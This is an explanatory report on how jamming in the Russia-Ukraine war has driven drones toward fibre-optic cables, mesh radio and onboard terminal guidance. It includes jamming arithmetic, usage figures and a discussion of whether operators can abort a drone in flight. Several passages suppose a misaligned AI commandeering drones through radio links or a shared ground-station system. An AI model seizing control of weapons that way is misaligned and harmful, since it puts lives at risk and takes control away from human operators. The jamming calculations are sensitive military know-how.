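# How electronic warfare is pushing drones toward onboard autonomy and disconnection

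## How drones depend on signals and how jamming breaks them

Electronic warfare is the military use of radio energy to find, deceive or disrupt an opponent's equipment. Russia and Ukraine have used it heavily against drones, especially two cheap kinds. An FPV ("first-person view") drone is a small craft, usually with four propellers, whose pilot sees through its camera using goggles. Most fly into the target and explode. A one-way attack drone is larger, flies hundreds of kilometres and also explodes on arrival. The best known is Russia's Geran, its version of the Iranian Shahed. At first, most drones of both kinds depended on outside radio signals. Each side learned to jam or fake those signals, so drone makers built drones that need fewer of them.

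That raises the questions of whether a drone that relies less on outside signals is harder for an outsider to take over, and whether it is also harder for its owners to stop after launch. The outsider might be an enemy army, a criminal group or a misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its makers did not intend. Both answers depend on whether commands can still reach the drone in flight and who can send them.

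### Commands, video and satellite navigation

An ordinary drone uses three signals. A control link carries the operator's commands to the drone, a video link sends the camera picture back, and satellite navigation (GPS and its Russian, European and Chinese counterparts) lets the drone work out where it is.

An enemy can jam or spoof any of these signals. Jamming drowns a signal in noise so that the receiver cannot use it. Spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver treats as real.

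When a jammer breaks the control link, the outcome depends on the drone's lost-link behaviour, meaning whether it is programmed to return, land, continue or destroy itself. In *Countering the Swarm*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, Pettyjohn and Campbell (2025) write that a remotely piloted drone usually returns to its home station or falls out of the sky. The survey *UAV Traffic Management* (2022) adds that losing the control link is far more critical for less autonomous drones. A Geran flying to stored coordinates carries on, for example, while an FPV drone is useless without its pilot.

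Jamming the video fills the pilot's goggles with static. The drone still responds to every command, but the pilot no longer knows which command to give.

Drones vary widely in how much they depend on satellite navigation. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, describes six months as a volunteer on a Ukrainian FPV team whose drones had no compass, no inertial navigation and no GPS receiver to jam. The pilot relied on knowledge of the terrain and on spoken directions from a navigator. GPS jamming does much more harm to a long-range drone with nobody watching its camera, and to many expensive reconnaissance craft. Pettyjohn and Campbell report that Russian GPS jamming kept most American-made drones from operating effectively in Ukraine. Spoofing can send a drone that relies on GPS to the wrong place while its instruments show nothing wrong. Pettyjohn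 and Campbell rate spoofing as less common than jamming, and note that a drone with a second means of navigation, such as inertial sensors or terrain mapping, costs more but may still find its target.

A drone's fallback for losing one signal can also depend on another. A drone programmed to fly home when its control link fails must be able to navigate there, so a jammer that blocks both commands and satellite navigation can prevent it from returning.

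### The arithmetic of jamming

A receiver fails when the noise reaching it is too strong compared with the signal it needs. Engineers express this as the jamming-to-signal ratio. In free space, with nothing in the way and equal antennas on both sides, it is

$$\frac{J}{S} = \frac{\text{jammer power}}{\text{operator power}} \times \left(\frac{\text{operator distance}}{\text{jammer distance}}\right)^2$$

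where both distances run to the drone. The square is there because radio power spreads over a growing sphere, so doubling the distance leaves a quarter of the strength. Course slides from the U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electronic Warfare* derive the same relation the other way up, as signal over jamming, with an extra term for each antenna's ability to concentrate power in one direction.

If an operator transmits with 1 watt from 10 km away and a 10-watt jammer is 500 m from the drone, the jammer has 10 times the power and is 20 times closer. Received power falls with the square of distance, so being closer gives the jammer a further factor of 400. Its signal therefore arrives 4,000 times stronger than the operator's, or 36 decibels (ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio), and the commands fail. Most of that advantage comes from distance, which the defender gets automatically because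 the jammer sits at the target the drone has to reach.

In one of the Academy's exercises, a radio-guided missile's receiver copes until the wanted signal drops below 6 percent of the jamming, which makes the jamming about 17 times stronger than the signal. That is a classroom figure and drone receivers vary, but 4,000 to 1 is far above it.

The same jammer has little effect at the start of the flight. If the drone flies in a straight line from its operator towards a jammer 10.5 km away, the operator's signal is nine times stronger than the jammer's when the drone is 1 km out. The two signals are equally strong at about 2.5 km, and the jammer's advantage grows as the drone flies farther. *Jamming Efficacy of Communications Links*, an article in the trade journal JED, criticizes practitioners for focusing on jammer strength and neglecting the distance between operator and drone. An operator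 who gets close enough to the drone can "burn through", meaning the signal at the receiver matches or exceeds the jamming.

Signals fade less predictably over real ground than in free space, so *A Robust UAV-Based Approach for Power-Modulated Jammer Localization Using DoA* (2024) replaces the fixed square with an adjustable exponent and adds a random term for terrain, obstacles and weather. If the exponent rises from 2 to 3 on both paths, the figure in the example rises from 4,000 to 80,000, because clutter weakens the signal from the more distant transmitter more. When the drone is near the target, the more distant transmitter is the operator's.

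Besides moving closer, the operator can use frequency hopping, in which the transmitter and receiver switch channels together in an agreed sequence. A jammer that cannot follow must spread its power over all the channels. With a hundred channels, each gets a hundredth of the power, and the jammer's advantage falls from 4,000 to 1 to 40 to 1. Using the Academy's threshold, and with the operator 10 km away, the drone can then get within about 770 m of the jammer before losing its link, instead of about 7.7 km.

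Hopping also helps less against a jammer matched to the radio protocol. *UAV Traffic Management* describes an experiment by Pärlin, Alam and Le Moullec, who tested such a jammer on two ordinary remote-control systems and compared it with one that sweeps across the band. At the same power, the matched jammer worked from 2.4 times as far away on one system and 5.7 times on the other. By the square law, the sweeping jammer would need roughly 6 and 32 times as much power to reach as far.

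Navigation satellites transmit from about 20,000 km up, so a jammer 10 km from the drone has a four-million-to-one advantage in signal strength from distance alone. The satellite signals survive ordinary noise because they are spread over a wide band with a code that the receiver knows, and some larger drones carry special antennas that filter out jamming. In *Eyewitness to war*, Schwennesen describes a January 2026 visit to a Ukrainian military drone workshop where these antennas were considered expensive and engineers assumed that satellite navigation would be unavailable near the front.

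In figures Jajcay kept for his own team in 2024 and 2025, enemy jamming brought down 31 percent of sorties, Ukrainian jammers switched on without warning brought down about 3 percent more, and interference from other drones at least another 3 percent. The figures cover one team using cheap analogue radios in one heavily contested sector. They leave out flights the team refused because of known jamming, which understates the problem, but include flights that commanders ordered into almost certain jamming, which overstates it. About a year later, Schwennesen's hosts said Ukrainian control links were holding up well thanks to frequency hopping, automatic channel switching and multiple receivers, though they worked on those links themselves and may have been inclined to praise them. Both accounts could be accurate if better radios spread in the meantime.

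### Why the video fails differently

Jamming works only on receivers. GlobalSpec's *EW 102*, a textbook on electronic warfare, explains that a drone's downlink is received at the ground station, so the jamming signal has to reach the ground station to disrupt it. A jammer beside the target is 500 m from the drone but 10.5 km from the pilot. If the drone sends its video with 1 watt, the 10-watt jammer's signal is only about nine times stronger than the video at the pilot's receiver, whereas it is 4,000 times stronger than the commands at the drone's receiver. Hills and trees between the jammer and the pilot would weaken the jamming further.

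Schwennesen found that video was the more vulnerable of the two links, and a persistent weak point on both sides. The Russian jammers he describes scan from elevated positions well behind the front, which gives them a clear path to Ukrainian pilots. Analogue video also occupies a wide band at fairly high power, so it is easy to find and overwhelm. Digital video resists jamming better but delays the picture, and his hosts thought the difference between a delay of 20 milliseconds and one of 100 could decide an attack. One engineer told him that the Russians were trying to blind the pilot rather than take control of the drone.

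Then there is the curve of the Earth. At the frequencies drones use, radio travels more or less in straight lines and stops at the radio horizon. For two antennas at heights h₁ and h₂ in metres, OneSDR's *Radio Horizon Calculator* gives the maximum distance in kilometres as

$$d = 4.12\,(\sqrt{h_1} + \sqrt{h_2})$$

The ATIS telecommunications glossary entry *radio horizon range (RHR)* gives the same formula in nautical miles. Its constant is based on four-thirds of the Earth's real radius, a standard way to account for the air bending radio waves slightly downwards.

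With the operator's antenna on a 4 m mast, a drone flying at 100 m has a radio horizon of 4.12 × (√4 + √100), or about 49 km. At 1 m above the ground, the horizon is 4.12 × (√4 + √1), or about 12 km. A drone attacking a target 20 km away therefore has a clear path to the operator while it cruises, but loses it when it descends below roughly 8 m, just before impact.

At 10 km, though, the formula predicts almost no trouble, because it assumes a smooth planet with no obstacles. Jajcay's team had plenty of trouble. Obstacles cut the connection when their drones flew near the ground, and the drones could not attack a target behind a hill or tall building at all. Pilots sometimes got around this by climbing, pointing the drone at the target and hoping that inertia would carry it there.

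Commands travel the same path, so the same obstacles weaken them. The video often fails first, because it needs more bandwidth and usually travels at a higher frequency, which passes less well through leaves and walls. In June 2026 RBC-Ukraine reported a Russian shift to a lower video frequency. One expected benefit was a steadier picture in low flight. Another remedy is to relay signals from higher up. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) cites a Russian military blogger's observation that Ukraine uses large multicopters to carry smaller drones and repeat their signals from above.

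Even without enemy jamming, a radio-controlled drone tends to lose contact with its pilot when the pilot's control matters most.

### Four degrees of disconnection

The ways out of this problem differ in how much they take away from the operator. They fall on a scale of four steps.

| Step | Operator's link in flight | What an outsider can attack by radio | Can the owner abort? |
|---|---|---|---|
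| 1. Radio-controlled | Radio, satellite or mobile network | Commands, video and any satellite navigation | Yes, while the link holds |
| 2. Cable-controlled | A thin glass fibre that unwinds behind the drone | Satellite navigation, if the drone uses it | Yes, until the cable breaks |
| 3. Self-steering at the end | Radio or cable until the last stretch | Any radio link, mainly before the software takes over | Yes before that point; afterwards only if a link survives and the software accepts the command |
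| 4. No operator link at all | None | Satellite navigation, if the drone uses it | No |

People call drones at all four of these steps "disconnected", but they mean different things by it. For a radio-controlled drone, disconnection is a failure caused by the enemy or the terrain. A fibre-optic drone doesn't use radio, but a cable connects it to its operator, who can probably stop it more easily than any of the other three while the fibre is intact. A self-steering drone is disconnected for part of its flight. TechCentral.ie's *Ukrainian drone pilots use AI to bypass Russian signal jamming* describes software that analyses the camera picture and keeps the drone heading for its target after it loses contact with the pilot. A drone with no operator link is disconnected for the whole flight by design.

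Whether a drone has a link is also separate from whether it chooses its own target. A Geran sent to fixed coordinates receives no commands in flight, but a person picked those coordinates before launch. A self-targeting drone, whose software selects the exact target, could in principle keep a working link.

A fiber-optic cable removes the radio path between operator and drone, but an intruder in the operator's computer could still send commands through the cable as easily as the operator can. A large part of the first question is therefore whether a misaligned AI would get in through a radio link or through the operator's computer, and jamming statistics provide little evidence about that.

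### Taking control, stopping and recalling

Commandeering a drone means taking control of it from its operator. *Learning Self-Awareness Models for Physical Layer Security in Cognitive and AI-enabled Radios* (2022) models one way to do this, in which ground transmitters send false commands over the drone's control link to change its path. The paper calls these transmitters jammers, although they spoof commands.

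Diverting a drone gives an outsider less control than commandeering it. The outsider can change its course, for example with a false satellite position, but can't use its camera or other controls. Switching the drone off gives even less control. An army loses the use of its drones when they are jammed, but when an outsider commandeers them, the outsider can also use them. Writers on the war often blur these distinctions. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army Research Centre based on 38 interviews, mentions systems that can jam or commandeer "drone navigation links", but commandeering a navigation link is usually diversion in the stricter sense.

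An operator can stop an attack under way (an abort) or bring the drone back (a recall). An abort can take as little as one command that gets through, and it still succeeds if the drone then crashes in a field. A recall requires a working link or a reliable way home, plus enough battery for the return. Many drones that an operator could still abort can no longer be recalled.

A pilot who loses only the video link can still call off the attack, but cannot see a reason to. If only the control link fails, the pilot may watch a civilian enter the picture and be unable to call off the attack.

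Unreachable time is the time between the last moment an operator can stop a drone and the end of its flight. One of Molloy's interviewees puts the speed of a small attack drone at 60 km/h. If such a drone flies itself over the last 500 m with no link, its unreachable time is 30 seconds. For a long-range drone launched without a link, it is the entire flight, which can last hours. Even drones flown by pilots had a little unreachable time, since Jajcay's pilots could no longer stop their drones once they were coasting down on inertia.

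### Chronology, 2022 to December 2026

- 2022: The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, puts the life of a Ukrainian drone at roughly seven days, FlightGlobal reports, though jamming is patchy: the Ukrainian officer Ihor Shutyi, in Euromaidan Press' *Jamming no longer works*, recalls almost none near Donetsk late that year.
- January 2023: Shutyi's unit moves to Huliaipole, in the south, and within two weeks loses three small quadcopters and sees a larger one crash under jamming.
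- May 2023: RUSI estimates Ukrainian losses at 10,000 drones a month and counts at least one major Russian jamming system per 10 km of front, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian drone losses “at 10,000 a month”*.
- Early 2024: Ukrainian jammers on vehicles drop Russian FPV drones in front of the trucks, but by autumn, Shutyi writes, the job takes seven frequency modules where one used to do.
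- March 2024: The Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov documents Russian FPV drones on fibre-optic cable, and Ukraine follows a week later, by Molloy's account; one manufacturer she interviewed says his company had built one in 2022.
- By early 2025: A video appears to show a Ukrainian FPV drone finishing its attack on a tank without its pilot, as described in TWZ's *Automated Terminal Attack Capability Appears To Be Making Its Way Into Ukraine’s FPV Drones*.
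- Spring 2025: Russian fibre-optic drones wreck Ukrainian supply traffic in Russia's Kursk region, which Euromaidan Press' *How Russia built a jam-proof drone force* treats as the turning point.
- December 2025: Beskrestnov releases footage of an operator steering a Shahed-type drone live at a Ukrainian vehicle, a move back towards the operator, reported in UNITED24 Media's *Guided Shahed Makes Its First Kill Attempt*.
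- February 2026: The satellite internet company Starlink cuts off Russia's smuggled terminals, some of which controlled Gerans, and Russian developers speed up their shift to mesh radio, in which drones relay each other's data.
- 2026: A year after his first account, Shutyi describes trench-level jamming as dying out, in Fragments' *The “Waiters” Are Everywhere, Trench Electronic Warfare and Mortars Are Dying Out*.
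- December 2026: Drones from all four steps of the scale are in use, and radio-controlled ones have not gone away.

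## Usage counts: fibre-optic cables and hardened radios

An army whose drones keep losing their radio links can replace the radio with a fibre-optic cable or build a radio that better resists jamming. Russia and Ukraine have done both, and most of the published numbers are about cables.

### Inside a fibre-optic drone

A fibre-optic drone is an ordinary FPV drone with a spool of glass fibre in place of the radio. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), the head of the Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Industries calls it simpler to build, in a sense, than the radio version, because it needs no radio modules, antennas or video transmitter. Instead, it carries a media converter, a small device that turns electrical signals into light and back, and the pilot's equipment does the same at the other end. Video travels to the pilot and commands travel to the drone on different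 wavelengths, so one strand can carry both at once.

The drone carries the spool, so the fibre unwinds and settles behind it rather than dragging through the trees for kilometres. Light crosses 50 km of fibre in about a quarter of a millisecond. A good telecom fibre loses about 0.2 decibels per kilometre, which leaves a tenth of the light after 50 km, and there is no competing noise at the receiver.

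Radio noise can't enter the glass fibre, so a jammer can't disrupt the link. The link also gives off no radio signal that an enemy could intercept or use to find the pilot. Hills don't block it, because the fibre follows the drone around them. UNITED24 Media's *Can Fiber-Optic Drones Be Stopped?* lists among the advantages the ability to fly through tunnels and enclosed spaces and to cruise only 20 to 50 m above the ground.

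The fibre adds weight and is fragile. Ukrainska Pravda reports that the spool weighs more than a kilogram, which leaves less capacity for the warhead or the battery, and manufacturers had to rebalance their drones around it. The drones are also slower and harder to fly. Drone fibre lacks the protective sheath of internet cables, and one spool maker said that a kink, an uneven layer or too much tension during winding ruins the reel. Soldiers were still complaining in January 2026 about fibre that unwound badly in flight.

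The length of the fibre sets the range. Most Ukrainian units worked at 15 to 25 km in early 2026. An expert quoted in RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) says the longest recorded cables reach 50 km. *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (Safronov, 2026) reports that 100 km reels were on sale in Russia in November. Longer reels are heavier, though. When Russia was testing fibre on the Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing attack drone, the radio specialist Beskrestnov expected it to reduce the drone's warhead size and range, according to ISW.

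Defenders have tried to cut the cable. A Ukrainian platoon commander told UNITED24 Media that he had heard from soldiers in another region about barriers of heated tungsten thread that break any fibre touching them. 404 Media's *War and Data Centers Are Driving Up the Cost of Fiber-Optic Cable* (2026) describes a 150 m fence of spinning barbed wire meant to catch fibre on the ground. The commander said that a drone whose fibre breaks loses control and falls, sometimes exploding. A fall from a height of 20 to 50 m takes two to three seconds, so the drone spends very little time in the air and out of contact unless it has software that takes over when the cable fails.

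The fibre also stays where it falls. In Ukrinform's *NG chief Pivnenko on enemy fiber-optic drones*, the commander of Ukraine's National Guard shows trees and fields along the front covered in it and compares it to a spider's web. Each strand starts at the launch point, so a fresh trail could lead an enemy to the pilot, but following one strand among hundreds in a field is presumably much harder.

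### How many there are

Ukraine's procurement figures are probably the most reliable, since they record deliveries under state contracts. According to defence ministry figures in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026), the military received 374,000 fibre-optic drones through the Defence Procurement Agency in 2025. By April 2026, that year's deliveries had already passed 92 percent of the 2025 total. That is about 344,000 drones in under four months, or at least 86,000 a month, compared with an average of 31,000 a month in 2025.

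Deliveries accelerated less than those averages suggest. Denys Shmyhal, the defence minister until January 2026, said that the armed forces had received 352,000 of these drones since July 2025, or roughly 59,000 a month. If his figure and the ministry's cover the same contracts, nearly all the 2025 drones arrived in the second half of the year, and monthly deliveries then rose by about 50%.

Delivery counts don't measure how many drones were flown. One crew commander told Ukrainska Pravda that his vehicle had made three or four runs under fire to deliver drones that turned out to be defective. The official totals also omit some drones. Shmyhal's excludes those from volunteers and those that units obtain with points earned for confirmed hits. Ihor Raikov, who runs the drone service of Ukraine's Khartiia brigade, said direct state supply met at most about a third of units' demand, and that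 the rest came from online military marketplaces, unit budgets and soldiers' own money.

The best-known figure for Russian production is less well supported. RBC-Ukraine's *Russia doubles fiber-optic drone production in 2025, ISW says* puts output above 50,000 a month, after doubling in 2025. ISW took that number from Alexey Chadayev, whose company makes the Knyaz Vandal, the fibre-optic drone that Russia used in Kursk. He has an interest in making output seem large, and he didn't disclose which three regions the factories are in.

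Chinese customs data provides a rough check on Chadayev's claim. Euromaidan Press, summarizing a Washington Post investigation, reports that China shipped 528,000 km of fibre-optic cable to Russia in August 2025, and 404 Media gives a peak of 717,500 km that November. Divided among 50,000 drones, those shipments come to about 10.5 km and 14 km per drone. That is a little short of the ranges soldiers describe, but it makes the claim believable as an order of magnitude.

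Estimates of total fibre demand don't fit as well. *Стало известно, что осложнит выпуск дронов на Украине* (Николаев, 2026), a summary of Financial Times reporting published by the Russian state news site Vesti, reports that drone makers' demand could reach 146 million km in 2026, up 155 percent. That implies about 57 million km in 2025, enough for 2.9 million drones with 20 km each. Ukraine's procurement count and a full year at Chadayev's rate add up to about one million drones. Wastage, stockpiles, longer cables and unofficial purchases could each explain part of the difference, or the demand estimate could be too high.

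### Shares of the fleet

The share of drones that fly on a cable varies even more. Among recent figures, the lowest is Ukrainska Pravda's and the highest comes from a drone operator in Gwara Media's *Russians expand area for using fiber optic drones in Kharkiv Oblast* (2026). The best evidence of change within one force is Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026), on Ukraine's National Guard. An earlier estimate from one of the Guard's brigades, in NV's *Ukraine's drone mastery overwhelms Russia's numerical superiority* (2025), shows how far a single unit can differ from the whole.

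| Date | Who gives the figure | What it covers | Fibre-optic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Raikov, Khartiia brigade, in NV | His brigade's FPV missions | "Probably" half |
| October 2025 | A Ukrainian platoon commander near Kharkiv, in UNITED24 Media | Russian sorties in his unit's area | 20–30% |
| October 2025 | The spokeswoman of Ukraine's 93rd Brigade, in UNITED24 Media | Russian drones used against her brigade | Half or slightly less |
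| January 2026 | A Ukrainian military analyst, in Ukrainska Pravda | All drones along the whole front | At most 15% |
| May 2026 | A Ukrainian drone operator, in Gwara Media | Russian attack drones in his part of Kharkiv region | 90% |
| 2026 | Tatarigami, founder of the Ukrainian analysis group Frontelligence Insight, in Euromaidan Press | Russian FPV drones in certain key sectors | 60% |
| September 2026 | Ukraine's National Guard, in Vivdych | Drones the Guard uses | 70%, up from about a fifth |

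Most of these figures can be true together, because they measure different things. A share of all drones will be lower than a share of FPV drones, because it also counts reconnaissance craft and bombers. Shares also vary by sector, because armies send scarce cable drones where jamming is worst or the target matters most.

Soldiers' estimates of the share of enemy drones that use fibre-optic cable are also biased upward, because jamming brings down many radio drones before anyone has to deal with them, while the fibre-optic ones get through. The 93rd Brigade's spokeswoman says her colleagues often find fibre reels beside damaged vehicles, including vehicles with jammers. The reels are good evidence that the weapon works, but they reveal little about what proportion of Russian launches used a cable.

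The 60 percent figure in particular shouldn't be applied to the whole Russian army. Euromaidan Press also reports that Russia launches 10,000 FPV drones a day, or about 300,000 a month. Sixty percent of that would be 180,000 fibre-optic drones a month, more than three times what Chadayev claimed in 2025. His figure would put the national share at about 17 percent. Russian output of fibre-optic drones has probably grown since then, but it would have to have roughly tripled for the article's broader statement, that most Russian FPV drones now use fibre, to be true.

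Most of the other drones are still radio-controlled, so they have a pilot too, which matters more for the question of control than the exact share. Judging by these counts, the most common response to jamming has been to keep the operator connected by other means. A pilot with an intact cable can turn the drone away at any point before impact.

The cable also gives the pilot more time to decide. The 93rd Brigade's spokeswoman describes Russian drones that land on a road and wait for a vehicle to pass. The pilot of such a drone can watch who is coming before taking off again. Nobody has published a count of how often pilots use a cable to call off an attack. These figures also don't separate out cable or radio drones that carry terminal guidance software.

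When a drone is flown by cable, the likelier target for a takeover is the ground station, the equipment the pilot uses to fly it. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in 2026 that dozens of different control systems were in use at the front and that operators had to carry three to five of them. Ukraine has since introduced a universal station to replace them. This gives soldiers less to carry, but an intruder, human or AI, who found a flaw in its software could gain access to many more drones than before. No source reports such an intrusion, and a single well-maintained system could equally be safer than dozens of improvised ones.

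### What the Kursk videos can support

The strongest claim about the effect of fibre-optic drones concerns Russia's Kursk region, which Ukrainian troops entered in August 2024 and left in March 2025. In *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*, written for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, Sutea (2026) finds that a disproportionate share of Russian fibre-optic strikes between August 2024 and September 2025 took place there, although Kursk was a small part of the front. Ukraine lost 25 percent more vehicles than Russia in the region, a ratio that Sutea calls unprecedented. Many of Ukraine's losses were supply trucks and personnel carriers, but they also included Abrams tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles.

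The evidence for where the strikes happened comes from videos that Russian war bloggers published. These videos are decent proof that a particular strike took place, but nobody can work out a success rate from them because bloggers leave out the drones that missed, broke their fibre or never found a target. A showcase unit with a new weapon and plenty of footage will also look more active than an ordinary unit elsewhere, so the concentration of strikes in Kursk could partly reflect how much footage from there was published.

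The vehicle losses are weak evidence for a different reason, because they had several causes. Ukraine supplied its troops in Kursk along a single route from Sumy to Sudzha, and artillery or ordinary drones would also have done serious damage to traffic on that road. Sutea writes only that the fibre-optic drones "contributed" to the ratio, and doesn't divide the losses by weapon.

Still, other accounts point the same way. A Ukrainian medic quoted by Sutea says that fibre-optic drones watched every route and that logistics "just collapsed". Euromaidan Press reports that Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit, damaged or destroyed hundreds of vehicles within a few weeks. It is reasonable to conclude that the drones did a great deal to make the Ukrainian position untenable, though this evidence can't quantify their contribution.

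### Glass from China

Both armies depend on China for the fibre. Russia had one factory, in Saransk, and Ukrainian drones put it out of action in spring 2025. Ukraine makes no optical fibre. The Moscow Times (2025) describes Silkworm, a Ukrainian-designed spool that fits various drones and ground vehicles, and quotes a Ukrainian source who said the country was using fewer and fewer Chinese spools. This reduces Ukraine's dependence on China for winding, which Ukrainian firms mostly do on homemade machines, but the fibre is still imported.

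Published figures for Ukraine's fibre imports conflict. The Washington Post gives 72 miles (116 km) for August 2025. The Insider's *How much are drone coils these days?* cites the Post but gives 116,000 km, apparently a conversion error. Neither figure can be Ukraine's full supply. At 15 km per drone, 116 km is enough for seven drones and 116,000 km for fewer than 8,000, but the military was receiving tens of thousands a month. Most of Ukraine's fibre must have come through middlemen, other countries or shipments that the customs data didn't capture.

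The Insider's investigation suggests that Russia's imports are hard to track as well. The Insider's partner, Nordsint, contacted Chinese companies in early 2026 while posing as a buyer for the Russian military, and several offered fibre for attack drones. Most of the suppliers named on the invoices do not appear in recent customs data. One trader said the price had risen from $13 a kilometre before Chinese New Year to about $30 afterwards, and another seller's quote was valid for an hour.

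Prices rose for Ukraine too. The defence ministry described two- to sixfold swings and began adjusting contract prices in March 2026 so that manufacturers could keep delivering. A Ukrainian soldier quoted by 404 Media said in May that the price of a 50 km spool had gone from $300 to $2,500. By November, Tom's Hardware's *AI data center buildout triggers massive fiber optic cable shortage* was reporting a tenfold price rise at one Ukrainian firm. AI data centres need huge amounts of fibre, so the two armies are competing with them for supplies as well as with each other.

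The soldier also said that fibre-optic drones were less common at the front than before. Roy Gardiner, an analyst in the same article, expects the scarcity to speed up the move to at least partial autonomy, because armies that can't afford cable will want another way around jamming. So far the figures don't show a general move away from cable. The National Guard reported its 70 percent share four months later, and the forecast for total fibre demand was still rising in November. But a poorer unit could switch to software well before the national totals changed.

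### Beyond Ukraine

Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, began using fibre-optic drones against Israeli forces in 2026, and RUSI's expert traced the weapon to the war in Ukraine. The Israeli military said in May that Hamas was flying them in Gaza. 404 Media reports that Iran used them in March against American targets, destroying a Black Hawk helicopter parked in Iraq. Sutea writes that Sudanese militias, Mexican cartels and the Chinese army "reportedly" have them too.

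None of these reports includes a count, but they show that a group without a large electronics industry can obtain a drone that jamming won't stop. A human still controls the drone, at least. Nets, guns and cutting the fibre still work against it, but an army that has spent its money on jammers gets no protection from them.

### Keeping the radio and hardening it

A Geran flies too far for any cable, so Russia has improved its radio links. The main tool is mesh radio, which needs a modem on every drone. A command can pass from the operator to one drone and then from drone to drone. If one crashes, the data can take another path.

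Relaying also makes jamming less effective, because the strength of the command signal depends on the drone's distance from the nearest friendly transmitter. In the earlier example, a relay drone 1 km away, transmitting with the operator's power, would cut the jammer's advantage from 4,000 to 40. With frequency hopping over a hundred channels as well, the commands would be stronger than the noise.

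Euromaidan Press explains that a defender has to jam every drone in a mesh to stop it, not just a few. That's true of the network as a whole, but defending a single building is easier. The drone attacking it still has to receive a signal from at least one neighbour, and a strong enough jammer at the target can prevent that.

Some of the evidence that Russia uses mesh radio is physical. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Equips Shaheds With Chinese Mesh Modems, Making Them FPV-Capable* traces the modems from small foam drones in early 2025 to Shahed-type drones in July and regular production by September. The Open Source Munitions Portal (OSMP, 2025) has a photograph of one recovered from a Gerbera, one of those foam drones. The label describes an ordinary industrial modem, but Ukrainian military sources identified it as a mesh module.

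Photographs of wreckage prove that some drones carried mesh modems, but not how many. Most of the evidence on scale comes from Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's defence minister. In Militarnyi's *Russian V2U Drone Equipped with Chinese Mesh Modem to Increase Efficiency*, he recalls dismissing an intelligence report that Russia was negotiating for hundreds of thousands of modems, and says that Russian forces now use them "everywhere". The Chinese manufacturer told The Insider's undercover buyers that it had many clients in Russia, but it might have said so to win a sale. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* describes Russia turning to mesh networks for long-range drones around the time it lost Starlink in February 2026.

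An operator can steer a Geran fitted with a camera and a mesh modem instead of leaving it to fly to stored coordinates. Aris (2026), in *Russia updates its drones to hit moving targets using "mesh" radios*, reports that Russian crews now retarget drones in flight. An operator who can do that can in principle also send the drone into an empty field. In this case, the response to electronic warfare has given a human more control than before.

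It has also given outsiders a radio link to attack where there used to be none, and each relay drone is one more receiver that might accept a false command. Whether it would accept one depends on how the network encrypts and checks its messages, which a photograph of a modem doesn't show.

The other improvement protects satellite navigation. An anti-jam antenna has several elements, each of which picks up the same signals at very slightly different times. The receiver multiplies each element's input by a weight and adds the results,

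$$y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_Nx_N$$

where x₁ to x_N are the inputs from the N elements. It chooses the weights so that the noise arriving from a jammer's direction cancels out, while most of the satellite signals survive because they come from other directions. In theory N elements can cancel jammers in up to N − 1 directions. Defenders therefore need more jammers, spread farther apart, to overwhelm a larger antenna. The same trick works against a false satellite signal if the receiver can tell which direction it comes from.

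*Russia is working to modernize its weapons on every front* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Beskrestnov warned in September that Gerans would soon carry 20-element antennas, which could in theory cancel jamming from 19 directions. This was a prediction from someone on the Ukrainian side, though he has a good record of spotting Russian hardware early. If he is right, the new antenna will make Gerans harder for Ukraine to jam or divert. It does not help the control link, however, so a Geran without a modem still can't receive an order to stop.

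## Field reports: terminal guidance after the link is lost

Cables and hardened radios keep the pilot connected, while terminal guidance is for flights that lose the connection. This usually happens close to the target, where jamming and low flight weaken the signal most. The pilot picks a target while the video is still clear, and onboard software steers the drone the rest of the way.

### From the pilot's choice to impact

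The fullest public description is in *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. She drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian military officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Drone makers told her that a system called VGI-9 was among the most widely used. The pilot first enters a PIN to unlock its targeting function, so an enemy who captures the drone can't use that function without the code. The pilot then flies to the target area as usual, with an enlarged view in one corner of the screen, and switches on the target lock when a target appears.

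The simplest kind of tracker stores a small patch of the camera picture and searches each new frame for the area that looks most like it. If the best match has shifted to the left, the drone turns left until the match is back in the centre. The tracker makes many of these corrections a second, bringing the drone down on whatever the patch shows. It runs on a computer on the drone, so it doesn't need the radio link.

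The Fourth Law, the Kyiv company behind much of the published evidence, demonstrated a more elaborate version to CSIS. The pilot found a moving truck in a zoomed-in part of the video and flipped a switch, and a red square appeared around the truck. One algorithm followed the truck while another flew the drone. A neural network, software that learns from example images, kept correcting the truck's outline as the truck moved.

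If the link survives after the lock, a VGI-9 pilot can still use the control stick to make what CSIS describes as small adjustments, for example towards thinner armour. CSIS also writes, more generally, that operators can override autonomous functions, but an override needs a working link.

The company's module, TFL-1, takes over for the final 400 to 500 m, according to Velhan in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, a summary of reporting by Le Monde. A profile of the company in the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor gives 500 m for the module and 500 to 1,000 m for the company's own drone. The pilot has to lock on before jamming cuts the link. CSIS reports that portable Russian jammers protect a radius of roughly 200 to 300 m around a valuable object, so a lock from 500 m is early enough against them, but it may be too late against a stronger jammer. In the earlier example,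 a 10-watt jammer beside the target cut off a frequency-hopping drone at about 770 m, well before the module would take over at 500 m.

Both VGI-9 and TFL-1 have a cruise mode for drones that lose contact before the pilot has locked on to the target. The drone keeps flying on its existing course until the pilot regains control. This works if the jammer is along the route and the drone flies out of its range before reaching the target. If the jammer is next to the target, the pilot doesn't get the picture back and can't lock on, so the drone needs a better radio or the pilot has to lock on from farther away.

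### Following a patch and recognising an object

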